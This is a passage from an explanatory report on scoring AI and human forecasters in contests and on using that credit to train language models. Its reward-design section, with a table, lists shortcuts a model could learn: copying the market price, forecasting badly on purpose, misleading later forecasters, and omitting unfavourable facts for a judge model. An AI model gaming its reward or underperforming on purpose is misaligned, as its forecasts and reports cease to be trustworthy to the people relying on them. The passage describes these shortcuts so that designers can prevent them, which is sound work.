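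A bootstrap handles most other complications, including credit that is hard to describe with a formula. The organiser draws as many events as the contest had, at random and with replacement, and recomputes the credit. After 2,000 repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. If the credit involves learned weights, the organiser has to relearn them in each repetition.

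With many entrants, some intervals will lie above zero by luck. If none of 20 independent entrants adds anything, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to. Dominus faced this problem with 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 437 of which clearly did worse than the price. Luck alone should make about two of the other 90 look better than the price, and exactly two did. They were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, which others had singled out beforehand, so Dominus still counts the results as some evidence of skill. Before the questions resolve, a contest's organizers can likewise name the entrants they want to test.

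### Audit the winners and report the result

Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* has rules that make an audit possible. Bots must run with no human in the loop and post their reasoning with each forecast. Each user may enter one bot for prizes, and bot makers must be willing to share their code or a description of it. With the code, an organiser can rerun a winning bot with the market price removed, check its search logs for leaked answers and see whether two winners are the same program.

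The report should include the score of a program that submitted the baseline every time, which Dominus calls the copier line. On ForecastBench's index, the line was 70.9 in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 entries were on or below it. Without the line, a reader would not know that an entry with an index of 68 did worse than copying the baseline.

The report should also give the credit in its original units. The superforecasters' published ForecastBench index fell 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their predictions and their 0.0173 improvement on the market price did not change. The index fell because it included a measure of average question difficulty, which rose as new questions resolved.

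### Use the credit to train a model

Several groups now train language models to forecast by rewarding them when questions resolve. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model researched each question with search tools that filtered out later information. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. It scored 0.254 on their version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about a twentieth of the cost. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be luck, but matching a much larger model is a real gain.

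A model trained this way learns whatever raises its reward, so each form of credit invites its own shortcut.

| Reward | Shortcut it could teach |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | Look up the market price and repeat it |
| Closeness to the market price | Never disagree with the market |
| Total from a market scoring rule | Mislead the next forecaster, then correct the price |
| Leave-one-out credit in an averaged forecast | Exaggerate, or err in the opposite direction to the others |
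| Shapley credit | Spread one clue over several entries |
| Improvement between the model's own runs | Forecast badly in the run without the information |
| A judge model's opinion of the evidence | Leave out facts that weaken the case |

To block the shortcut of forecasting badly on purpose, the run without the information should come from a separate, frozen copy of the model.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the model's score doesn't discourage the model from copying the price when it is trained with GRPO, a common method that Afifi and colleagues used. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others. The baseline's score is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out.

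On Bridgewater's heavily traded markets, the price alone achieved about 97% of the improvement that the best blend made over always saying 50%. A model that learns to look up the price therefore has little left to gain from research. Putting the price in every prompt removes the gain from looking it up. Every answer can then start from the price, and differences in reward come from where the answers depart from it.

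The remaining signal is weak. If the price is 60% and the true chance is 70%, an answer of 70% still scores worse than copying the price when the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The average gain over copying is 0.01, and the standard deviation is nine times as large. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* adds that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened.

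Market prices give a steadier training signal than outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found that training on the true probabilities is orders of magnitude faster than training on outcomes, and that treating market prices as the true probabilities seems to work well. But a model rewarded only for matching the market gets no reward for improving on it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends combining market-based and outcome-based rewards.

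Training a model on both outcomes and market prices at once teaches it to understate the information it adds. Suppose the model is penalised equally for its Brier score against the outcome and its squared distance from the market price. A model whose own estimate is 90% when the price is 70% then does best by reporting 80%, which is only half of its difference from the market. An organiser who knows the weights can undo this by doubling the reported distance from the price. Training on prices first and then on outcomes alone would be simpler.

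A model also learns from any future information that leaks into its training questions. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) left 16 months between the last outcome in its training data and the first test forecast, and removed example solutions that contained future information. Training on questions that are still open avoids such leaks. The paper's reward also penalised the model for filling its context, which limits costs but discourages long searches for obscure evidence.

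Some groups now reward models directly for trading profits, and *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) argues that designers should therefore work on the market as well as the trader. A trading reward favors being early as well as being right, so a model could learn to trade quickly on headlines unless the market groups orders into batches.

The choice of accuracy score may matter too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with five different proper scores as rewards. Most improved on the untrained model, but their errors had different mixtures of bias, noise and missing information. The main comparison used one training run per score, though the difference between the log and Brier scores persisted in repeat runs. If the pattern holds, an organiser could vary the reward to train several forecasters with different errors from one model, without finding any new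 information. Their combined forecast would improve, and a contest using leave-one-out credit would pay them for the improvement as if each had found new information.
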